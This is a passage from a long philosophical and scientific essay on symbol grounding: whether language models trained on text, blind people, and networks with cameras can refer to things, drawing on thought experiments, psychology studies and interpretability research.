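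The first stage avoids borrowed meanings, but only by setting a very low standard for what counts as meaning. A washing machine could do much the same by picking an arbitrary code the first time it entered each stage of its cycle and reusing that code afterwards, yet few people would say the codes meant anything to it. The symbols also cannot be wrong. Taddeo and Floridi say that even an action performed by mistake gives its symbol a meaning, so the robot cannot make an error like mistaking a fox for a cat.

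The later stages seem to break the condition. Taddeo and Floridi suppose an environment that gives more energy to agents that form stable links. A programmer who sets up that environment chooses what counts as success, which is their own objection to simulated evolution in the CLARION proposal. A natural environment might offer the same rewards without anyone choosing them, but they do not show that it would. One critic has since argued that the proposal fails their own test. Their 2007 paper describes a design and a possible history, but they did not build or simulate either, so unlike Steels and Vogt they have no results to show that the proposal works.

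### Whether a person could pass

In criticising the Kismet experiment, Taddeo and Floridi say we can correctly assume three things about human learners but not about machines: an inborn readiness for language, an existing language, and a community that can teach it. A child therefore seems to break both prohibitions, since infants are born with strong biases that make language easy to learn and parents supply words such as "horse". Cangelosi notes that most attempts to build robots without such biases had failed to teach them realistically complex concepts. But nobody concludes that a child's words mean nothing to the child, so failing the condition cannot show that a robot's words are meaningless.

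Taddeo and Floridi can reply that they are asking how meaning begins, not how a newcomer acquires it. Language must have started among creatures that had none, so an explanation that starts with a teacher cannot cover how it began. This is a good reason to apply their condition to an account of the origin of meaning, but not to each machine separately. Steels points out that agents who join an established group learn the words the group already uses. If every robot had to satisfy the condition for itself, the founders' words could have meaning but the newcomers' could not, even if both used them equally well.

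If the condition is applied to a whole line of creatures, people meet it, because natural selection shaped them without understanding anything. Robots fail it for as long as people design them, however their words work. The condition therefore tests a system's history. A more useful test is whether the connection between symbol and thing now works without an interpreter, as it did for Shakey's position for the box. Steels's agents pass this test, since they could go on naming chips, coining words for new colours and correcting one another with no people present. But the experiments give them no use for the words outside the game.

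## Whether a network trained only on text can refer to things

Steels's agents had sensors and invented their own small vocabulary, whereas a language model trained only on text has no sensors and uses an enormous vocabulary that people invented. If such a model answers a question with "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence is true and anyone who reads it will think of a city. The dispute is over whether anything inside the model is also about that city, or whether the reader supplies the whole connection.

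### Vectors instead of arbitrary symbols

Renaming every symbol in the bus program made no difference, because the names were arbitrary. A language model's vectors are not arbitrary in this way. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns a vector for each. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" is close to "kitten" and far from "truck".

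*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) sets out the arithmetic of a training step. The model scores every token as a candidate for the next one. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "Paris is the capital of" has only three possible next tokens, and the model scores "France" 2, "Texas" 1 and "Louvre" 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The text continues with "France", so training raises that score in proportion to 0.33, the gap between its probability and 1, and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. After a vast number of such steps, the model's vectors reflect much about how people use words.

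But this calculation doesn't involve a city. "France" counts as correct because it is the next word in the text, and it would still count as correct if the writer had been mistaken. A language model therefore looks much like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, except that it has far more text and retains more of it.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that training on text alone is not enough, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and nothing about life on land, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

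In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two people, A and B, and learns to impersonate B. It can manage everyday chat. When A describes a homemade catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply with praise, because B used to praise A's ideas. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus cannot say anything useful because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

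The story has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models perform. Current models give sensible advice about bears because their training text, unlike the chat on the cable, includes plenty of it. But the claim about meaning does not depend on whether a model can give such advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what somebody intends to communicate with it. By that definition, the model's sentence about Paris, though true, has no meaning on the model's side unless the model intends to tell somebody something.

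Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, relate this to an older distinction between what words mean in a language and what a speaker means by them on a particular occasion. The word "Paris" could keep its ordinary meaning in a model's output even if the model meant nothing by it. The octopus argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that models mean things as speakers do than to the claim that their words refer.

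### What a learner could recover from true statements

Bender and Koller also considered a system that reads program code without seeing a program run. Critics replied that code contains tests. A programmer might write "assert x == 3" after the line "x = 3", and programmers rarely write tests they expect to fail, so the text gives clues about what the code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues.

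In one model of language learning, each expression of a language has a value in each context where it makes sense. The learner can ask an infallible source whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and must build a representation of each expression from a finite number of answers. A second program, with no access to the source, must then use any two representations to determine whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. If this is possible, the learner can "emulate" the language.

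The first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, such as sums of whole numbers. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one with the same value, which is "8". It also gets "8" for "5+3", so the second program can identify the two sums as equal. This method always works, but it establishes only which expressions are equal, not what 8 is. The same answers would fit any other subject with the same pattern of equalities.

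The second theorem covers languages in which an expression's value can change with context. Merrill and colleagues imagine short programs that test whether a number *n* is less than *M*, a secret number that may be infinite. If the learner asks whether the test is true for 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time, *M* could be 1,001 or infinite. The learner would build the same representation in both cases, even though the test for 2,000 is false if *M* is 1,001 and true if *M* is infinite. No finite number of questions is enough, because some larger finite *M* would always fit the same answers.

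This limit is real but narrow. It arises because there are infinitely many possibilities, so a person who could check only one number at a time would face it too. If *n* cannot exceed 1,000, the learner can find *M* in about ten questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues also allow no errors, a standard no English speaker would meet.

In their model, a value may depend on the surrounding text but not on the outside world, such as which dog is in the room. They suspect that including the outside world would make the learner's task harder, and they prove nothing about natural languages. For the sentence about Paris, their learner could discover at most that "Paris" and "the capital of France" have the same value, which leaves open whether that value is a city in Europe.

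### Five kinds of grounding

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this question the vector grounding problem. They circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2026. They ask whether a network's vectors and outputs can be about things outside language, whatever human readers make of them. They think much of the confusion comes from using "grounding" for five different connections, which look like this for the word "Paris":

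| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's representations of perception or movement | "Paris" and a stored view of the Seine |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Paris" and "capital" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding and another's | Two people checking that they both mean the French city |
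| Epistemic | A word and a store of knowledge | "Paris" and its entry in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Each of the other kinds links one representation to another, leaving open what the second one is about. A stored view of the Seine needs a connection to the river as much as the word "Seine" does. They make an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. That would account for the function words that were hard to ground in Harnad's scheme.

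Coelho Mollo and Millière's treatment of sensorimotor grounding is a little unfair to Harnad, whose account starts with light from a real horse falling on a sensor. But Harnad said that the resulting icon does not mean a horse. Causal contact with a thing is therefore not enough for reference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have to say what else is needed.

### Causes and a history of selection

They borrow their answer from theories of how states in an animal's brain represent things. On these theories, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

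1. **Causal link.** The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
2. **Selection history.** Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information.

The second condition gives the state a function, much as hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why animals still have them. It also explains how a state can be mistaken. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges is in error if it fires when there is no edge. The robot that stores CAT on seeing a fox would be wrong for the same reason, if its way of producing CAT had survived training because it helped the robot deal with cats. Newell's notion of designation gives no basis for calling this a mistake.

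Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the first condition. People live in Paris, govern from it and draw maps of it. What they write reflects this, and training on that text shapes the model's weights. The model's connection to Paris is indirect, but so are many people's connections to the things they talk about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have learned about it from others.

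The second condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in training is to predict the next token, which depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to people's preferences. For example, judges might compare two answers, one naming Paris as the capital of France and the other naming Lyon, and choose the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely, and the internal states that led to "Paris" are kept because they carried correct information about France. Such a model can often be wrong and still refer, since a wrong answer is a case where its internal states fail to perform their function.

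Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough for a network to refer to things. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation needs to store less than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which came to track the positions of the pieces. They expect this only in limited domains with strict rules.

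Their account has an odd consequence, which they accept: two networks with identical weights and behaviour can differ in whether their states refer to anything. If an untrained network's random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, it would write "Paris is the capital of France" whenever the trained model did, but its states would refer to nothing, because no process had selected them. Taddeo and Floridi's condition also made grounding depend on a system's history, and it has the same drawback. If reference makes no difference to what a system does, it cannot help explain the system's behaviour.

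*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related doubt about what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that grounding and understanding are separate. For example, cells in the visual system can represent edges without understanding anything about them.

### Why cameras and bodies do not settle it

On this account, a model does not need a camera or a body to refer to Paris, just as a person does not need to have handled uranium to talk about it. Having a camera or a body is also not enough. Training a network to match photographs with captions rewards it for tracking what the photographs show only as far as this improves the matching. If engineers attach a finished language model to a robot and never adjust it according to whether the robot's actions succeed, the model's states have the same history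 as before.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a body can contribute to reference if training depends on what the body achieves. In their 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they point to newer robot models that learn from images, instructions and movements together. They also warn that a network's states may track features of the world that match no human concept, because its training is so unlike a human life. A state that researchers label "Paris" might therefore be about something slightly different from Paris.

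### Whose beliefs training selects for

The weak point in this argument is its reliance on human judges, who can be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that training on text gives a network states that represent which words occur together, and that later training on human judgments shifts those states towards representing what people believe. If most judges thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would preserve the states that led to the answer "Sydney", and those states would be performing their function perfectly even though the capital is Canberra.

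Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, adds that theories based on selection became credible as accounts of animals that had to feed and flee. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry whatever anyone believes about flies, whereas a language model's connection to the world comes from the people who rate its answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that teachers also correct children according to their own beliefs, and the children still learn to refer to Australia. This is fair, but children also have other ways to find out that their teachers are wrong. The objection shows that a model's reference depends heavily on how careful its judges are, but not that the model fails to refer, since judges who look up the answer pass on a standard that depends on Australia itself.

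Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the 2026 summary, worried that the theory is too generous. Engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machinery until their internal states guide behaviour successfully, so the controllers should have grounded states too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they do not treat reference as a sign of a mind. But then the claim "this model refers to Paris" is much less impressive than it sounds.

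### Words that refer because a community uses them

A simpler defence uses a theory of names developed by the philosopher Saul Kripke. On this theory, people give a thing a name, others pick up the name from them, and later speakers refer to the thing because they are part of this chain. They can refer to Napoleon without having met him or knowing much about him. Rhee describes two recent applications of this idea to language models. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text are not bare strings, because they come with a history of people using them to refer. Steffen Koch argues that models can join the chain, at least for proper names and some similar terms.

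On this view, "Paris is the capital of France" is about Paris no matter what produces it, as long as the word "Paris" comes from the community's use of it. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the marks would refer to nothing, because their shape would not depend on anyone's use of the name. A language model's output does depend heavily on how people have used the name.

This is probably the most secure of the positive answers, but it establishes the least. It gives a model's words the same derived meaning as the words in a printed book, and Harnad never denied that those are about things. Someone who agrees with Dennett that human thoughts also have only derived meaning will not mind this limit. The view also does little to explain names that a model makes up, such as one for a new chemical compound. The chain for such a name has to start with the model, as it did with Steels's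 agents and "wabado".

### Whether relations among words are enough

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture much of meaning, in the sense used in conceptual role theories. On this view, the model's state for Paris is about Paris because of its links to "France", "capital", "Seine" and thousands of other things.

Relations among learned vectors can help match words to pictures. Suppose one network has learned vectors for the words "cat", "kitten" and "truck", and another, which has never processed text, has learned vectors for pictures of the three. In each set, two items are close together and the third is far away. This pattern alone shows which picture is the truck, but not which of the other two is the kitten. With more words and pictures, such ambiguities tend to disappear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes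 a study in which a program sorted pictures into ten named categories in this way, without labelled examples. It got 51.1% right, where guessing would get 10%.

This weakens the worry behind the campsite reading, because a structure the size of a language may fit very few subjects, whereas five predicates and three facts fit many. But as Harnad pointed out in 1993, a symbol system with only one possible interpretation could still be ungrounded. In the picture study, a second network had to supply the pictures and a program had to do the matching.

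Relations alone also have trouble picking out particular things. If an exact copy of France existed elsewhere in the universe, its capital would stand in all the same relations as Paris. The model's sentence would presumably still be about our Paris, because our Paris influenced the text. So relations may explain much of what a model knows about capital cities, but the causal chain has to explain why it refers to our Paris. Ramidi and Scharp themselves resist the conclusion that networks have found the structure of reality, since all the data come from people living on Earth.

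### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, who had helped to formulate the zero semantical commitment condition, thinks that language models work without any grounding of their own. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or put the question to a model and interpret its output. Each method yields a set of claims. They call the model's answer sound if every claim drawn from its output is also among the claims drawn from the texts.

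For example, if the texts list light, carbon dioxide and water as what photosynthesis needs, an answer of "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. Adding "soil" makes it unsound, which counts as a hallucination under this definition. A refusal to answer is always sound, because it contains no claims. Soundness is judged against reliable texts, so a sound answer can still be false if the texts are wrong.

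Floridi and colleagues draw a diagram in which people have a further connection to the world, through experience, that the model lacks. They say that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France. It succeeds because writers have already connected the words to the city, and a human reader turns its output back into a claim. The model thus circumvents the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They accept that a model inherits structure from human grounding, but insist that "inheritance is not possession".

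This is a good description of where the model's information comes from, but a weaker argument against reference, because Floridi and colleagues drew the diagram without a connection between the model and the world and did not prove that none exists. They extend the verdict to cameras and robots, arguing that these process digital representations of the world and do not experience it. Harnad had already answered a similar point by saying that light produces only code at the retina too. If processing a representation rules out grounding, it is hard to see how people could be grounded. Floridi and colleagues would have to say that conscious experience makes the difference, which brings them closer to Searle than to Harnad.

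Harnad also holds that text alone leaves a language model ungrounded, but for a different reason. He distinguishes between direct grounding, which people get from their own experience, and indirect grounding, which they get from descriptions of other people's experience. Someone who has never been to Paris can learn about it from a book because they have seen streets and rivers, so enough of the book's words are already grounded. A model trained only on text has only descriptions, so for Harnad it is in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary.

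Harnad and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because they use "grounded" differently. Harnad means able to pick out horses and cities through one's own senses, which a model without sensors cannot do. Coelho Mollo and Millière mean that a state is about something. Harnad has admitted that he cannot prove this sensory ability is necessary for meaning, so his view does not prove that the model's sentence isn't about Paris.

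### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks both sides treat reference too simply, as a single link between a word and a thing. He proposes that a word refers through a profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and corrections that together pick something out. We judge whether someone means Paris by whether they can tell it apart from Paris, Texas, recognise it under another description, draw the right conclusions and accept correction, because we can't look inside their mind. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, but Rhee argues that a model can have a profile too, derived from the traces that human profiles have left in text.

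Context determines which part of a profile is active. After "The Louvre is in", the model should use information about Paris, France, but in a conversation about Texas, it should use information about the town of Paris, Texas. Rhee attributes many false answers to the wrong profile being active. As evidence that profiles have some causal role inside a model, he cites an experiment in which researchers amplified one internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet and the model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

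Because a profile can be rich for one subject and thin for another, it makes more sense to ask how well a model refers to Paris than whether it refers at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account supports this, since training can ground a model's states only in areas where judges attended to accuracy. Rhee reports no measurements, but some follow from his account. Researchers could reword a question about Paris in many ways, mention Texas in the context, or insist on something false, and count how often the answers stay correct. They could also alter the internal state associated with Paris and check whether answers about Lyon change. A model would probably do very well on Paris and much worse on a village that appears on only one web page.

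Even with an excellent score, the model would differ from Shakey, which could update BOX1 by looking again. If France moved its capital to Lyon, a model trained only on text would go on naming Paris until somebody retrained it or told it about the move. Its connection to the city depends on what people write, and lasts only as long as they keep writing. But most people are connected in much the same way to the capital of a country they have never visited, and few doubt that they can refer to it.

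## What people and networks learn about the physical world from language alone

Harnad's distinction between direct and indirect grounding leaves open how much the senses have to contribute. Researchers can investigate this by studying learners who lack some or all senses, such as people born blind and language models trained only on text. If either can learn much of what sighted people know about the look and feel of things, language conveys more about the physical world than the example of the Chinese dictionary suggests.

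### Animals and colours for people born blind

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take the word to describe their texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. They recruited 20 adults blind from birth and 55 sighted adults, 20 of whom took part in the laboratory and 35 online. The blind and laboratory groups sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

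The researchers compared the groups' piles using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of judgments follow the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between blind and sighted people was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people consistently put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, and polar bears with sheep and swans because all are white. The blind participants' colour piles showed no such groups.

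Blind people did worst on colour, even though sighted people find it the easiest of the three to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but can't infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a mammal.

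This kind of inference misses details. Only sighted people put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate texture group. Individual blind participants matched the online group's ranking of animals by size about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for the sighted people in the laboratory. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports, for example, that both groups in this study judged elephants larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

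A later, more detailed study of colour from the same laboratory, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), had 20 blind and 19 sighted adults name the usual colours of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that its people use for power. The blind participants therefore lacked some facts about colours but understood why things have the colours they do.

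In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other.

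Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group. For blind people the figure was 0.59, and GPT-4's correlation with people in either group was about 0.5. Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from them. On the size of the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated with the blind group's (0.6) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23).

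The explanations differed too. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", though it had never processed an image of one. Sighted people write such phrases, so the explanation is not evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

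These studies do not show that a learner with no senses could understand words, because blind people can touch, hear and move. Colour comes closest to a test of language alone, since nothing in touch or hearing resembles it. Harnad can treat "red" for a blind person much as he treats "zebra" for someone who has never seen one. But the studies count against the stronger idea that understanding each word for something visible requires sight.

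Experience also affects what people associate with a word. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people asked to express words in gestures did so less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for objects people can handle. They also listed fewer directly perceptible features of animals than sighted people did. These differences don't show that blind people mean something other than tigers when they say "tiger".

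### Sentences and arm movements

Many psychologists who support grounded cognition make the bolder claim that understanding a word involves partly re-enacting the sensing or moving that goes with it. If so, reading about an action should affect how the reader moves.

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an experiment in which participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by reaching for a button either nearer to the body or farther away. People responded faster when the reach matched the direction of the action in the sentence, for example when they reached away from themselves after reading "Close the drawer". Other researchers often cited this as evidence that the body takes part in understanding language.

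In a replication that Richard Morey and colleagues published in 2022, 18 laboratories agreed on the method and analysis in advance. None found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate of its size was close to zero. This removes one of the best-known behavioural results supporting re-enactment, though the laboratories tested only one version of the experiment.

Supporters can still point to evidence that reading action words activates the parts of the brain that control movement. But *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) reports the concern that much of this evidence is correlational. The activity might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or a side effect. Studies of blind people help test whether it is necessary, since someone who has never seen cannot re-enact seeing. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges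 in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind still have brain networks that specialise in living things, although blind people judge how similar two birds are somewhat differently from sighted people.

### How models rate words

Psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of words from large numbers of people, so people and models can be compared on far more than colour. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two such collections, with ratings from 829 and 3,500 people, and asked four language models to rate the same 4,442 or so words. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about how much people experience a thing through each of six senses or through actions of five parts of the body, for example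 how much they experience a flower by smelling it.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model's ratings matched an individual person's with how well two people's ratings matched each other. The table shows how often the model's match was not significantly worse.

| Model | Training data | General qualities | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
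| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |

The two text-only models fell short of people on every sense and every part of the body. Gemini learned from images and still fell short on everything except the general qualities. But GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities that people associate most closely with vision, and this association accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26%. Xu and colleagues warn that they could not isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclose little about how they train their models. GPT-4 may also have benefited from more or better text.

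Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on actions. People may rarely write down which part of the body they use to do something, or knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colours does. If the first explanation is right, more detailed writing could supply the missing information.

A model may also have learned more than its ratings show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) mentions a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. This training may have taught the model new facts about the senses, or only how people use the rating scale.

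### What comes to mind without prompting

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". They repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever properties or situations a word brought to mind. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In the first, each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and another model sorted these into four categories: sensing and moving, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and words merely associated with the noun.

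If models listed properties as people do, a word for which half of people's answers concern emotion would also score high on emotion for the models. The best of the 21 models reached an average correlation of only 0.38 with people, while Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models listed more associated words and fewer emotions than people did. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

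The people in this experiment listed properties of German words, while the models worked with English translations. That could have lowered the scores, but a second experiment with 235 abstract words gave nearly the same result, with a best model score of 0.37 against 0.92 for people. Checking a sample of the sorting by hand also made little difference.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best one reached 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people. On this task, larger models did better. So current models can rate quite accurately how much a word has to do with emotion when asked, but they don't bring emotion up as people do. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause, since models without it came moderately closer to people.

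This psychological difference is real, but it is weak evidence about whether a model's words refer to anything. Blind and sighted people also list different features for an animal, yet they are talking about the same animal. The results bear more directly on sensorimotor grounding, but even there they measure which associations come up first, and a model has learned more than that.

Some tests provide even less evidence about grounding. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told 13 models or model versions about a "kluben", an invented object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to make up a story about it, imagine its emotions and relate its warmth to its absorption of light. Each answered five times, and ChatGPT-4o scored the answers out of 60 for qualities such as creativity and logic. OpenAI's o3 averaged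 56.6, and a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, averaged 50.2, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Oka concluded that some models may be acquiring the capacities that the grounding problem requires, but the test cannot show this. Klubens do not exist, so the word has nothing to connect to. A model's story can score well by combining familiar words consistently, whether or not "warm" and "soft" mean anything to the model.

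### Colours and game boards inside networks

A model's answers may not reveal everything it has learned, so researchers also examine its vectors. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in models trained only on text with a standard map of how people perceive colours. On the map, red is closer to orange than to green, and the vectors showed some of the same pattern, which must have come from how people write about colours.

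Kenneth Li and colleagues studied the network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. Because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, they also altered the activity to match a different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, which is good evidence that it relied on a representation of the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe worked if it was trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

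Othello is an easy case for a learner that has only text, because the list of moves completely determines the position. No rule of language fixes where a city is, but Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that probes could recover the approximate locations of places, and the dates of events, from language models' internal vectors.

Newer methods let researchers look for many properties at once without choosing one in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's activity into many separate features, which researchers can examine for recognisable themes. Chlapanis and colleagues used this tool on two versions of Google's Gemma 3. For most of the qualities that people had rated, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. In some cases the feature tracked people's ratings better than the model's own answers did, which supports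 the idea that answers understate what a model has learned.

Chlapanis and colleagues also held certain features at a high level while the model listed properties. A feature linked to social life increased the share of social properties by 14.7%, and one linked to the senses increased sensory properties by 5.3%. They call these results exploratory because some features also responded to unrelated words and both models belong to one family.

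### Separate tokens for scenes and speech

These studies looked at networks that had finished training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues watched a link between words and situations develop during training. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include both what people said and notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother.

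A model normally uses the same token for "book" in a scene description and in speech. Wu and colleagues gave the word two unrelated tokens, one for scenes and one for speech, so that the model had to learn from the transcripts that they belong together. They then tested it on 100 nouns. In one test, the scene describes a child asking for a new book, and the child says "I love this". The researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with the speech token for "book", and compared this with the likelihood when the child asked for something else, such as a toy.

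Wu and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. If the matching scene raises the probability of "book" from 1% to 4%, the word's surprisal falls from about 4.61 to 3.22. The difference, 1.39, is the scene's contribution, which they call the grounding information gain.

The gain grew during training. At first it was larger for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other, as one would expect if the model were just memorising pairs. Later this relation weakened while the gain kept growing, so memorising pairs does not fully explain the gain.

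The researchers traced the link to attention heads, the components behind the variables that Yang and colleagues found. In a 12-layer model, certain heads, mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from the scene token for "book" to the position just before the speech token. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads. Switching them off raised the average surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, so its typical probability fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the average surprisal at 4.76. Other heads in layers 3 and 4 gathered information around the scene token, but the model did just as well without them.

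The effect appeared in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It was almost absent from LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size summary and cannot look up an earlier item by its content. The LSTMs learned which tokens tend to occur together but could not use this to predict the right word. A network's design therefore affects whether it can learn such links, even from identical data.

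### Harnad's objection to correlations with symbols

Harnad objected in 1993 that the states of networks with symbolic input correlate only with "yet another set of symbols", and the same objection can be made to much of this evidence.

In the children's transcripts, for example, a scene token for "book" is as arbitrary as the speech token, and the model learns only that the two go together. Wu and colleagues accept that this experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols connect to one another. The person who wrote the scene notes had watched the child, much as a doctor examines the patient for an expert system.

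The objection also applies to probes of text-trained models. The colour map came from research on human eyesight, and the researchers, not the model, compared it with the model's vectors. The comparison shows that text written by sighted people preserves some of the structure of colour. On a causal theory of reference, this may be enough to ground the model's colour words, because the text depends on the colours. But Harnad requires the system's own senses to provide the connection, and a text-trained model has none.

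A second experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to what he asked for. They replaced the scene notes with photographs and used conversations about those photographs as the speech. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors. For comparison, they used image-editing software to replace the object being discussed with something else. The matching photograph again made the right word more likely, though the effect was somewhat smaller. Switching off the aggregate heads reduced the effect.

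The network in this experiment receives input that depends on light from real objects and that nobody has first described in words. The objection that it links symbols only to other symbols therefore doesn't apply, nor does it apply to image-trained models such as GPT-4 to the extent that their ratings depend on what they learned from pictures. The network still falls well short of Harnad's Total Turing Test, because it cannot pick up a book or find out that it has mistaken a box for one.

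## Neural networks with cameras and robot bodies

The network that Wu and colleagues trained on photographs could link the word "book" to a picture of one but could not reach for a book. Other researchers have connected larger networks of this kind to robot arms. These systems have the cameras, motors and learning that critics of symbolic AI asked for. They also allow a direct test of grounding, because an experimenter can change a word in the instruction and see whether the arm acts differently.

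### From pixels and words to movements

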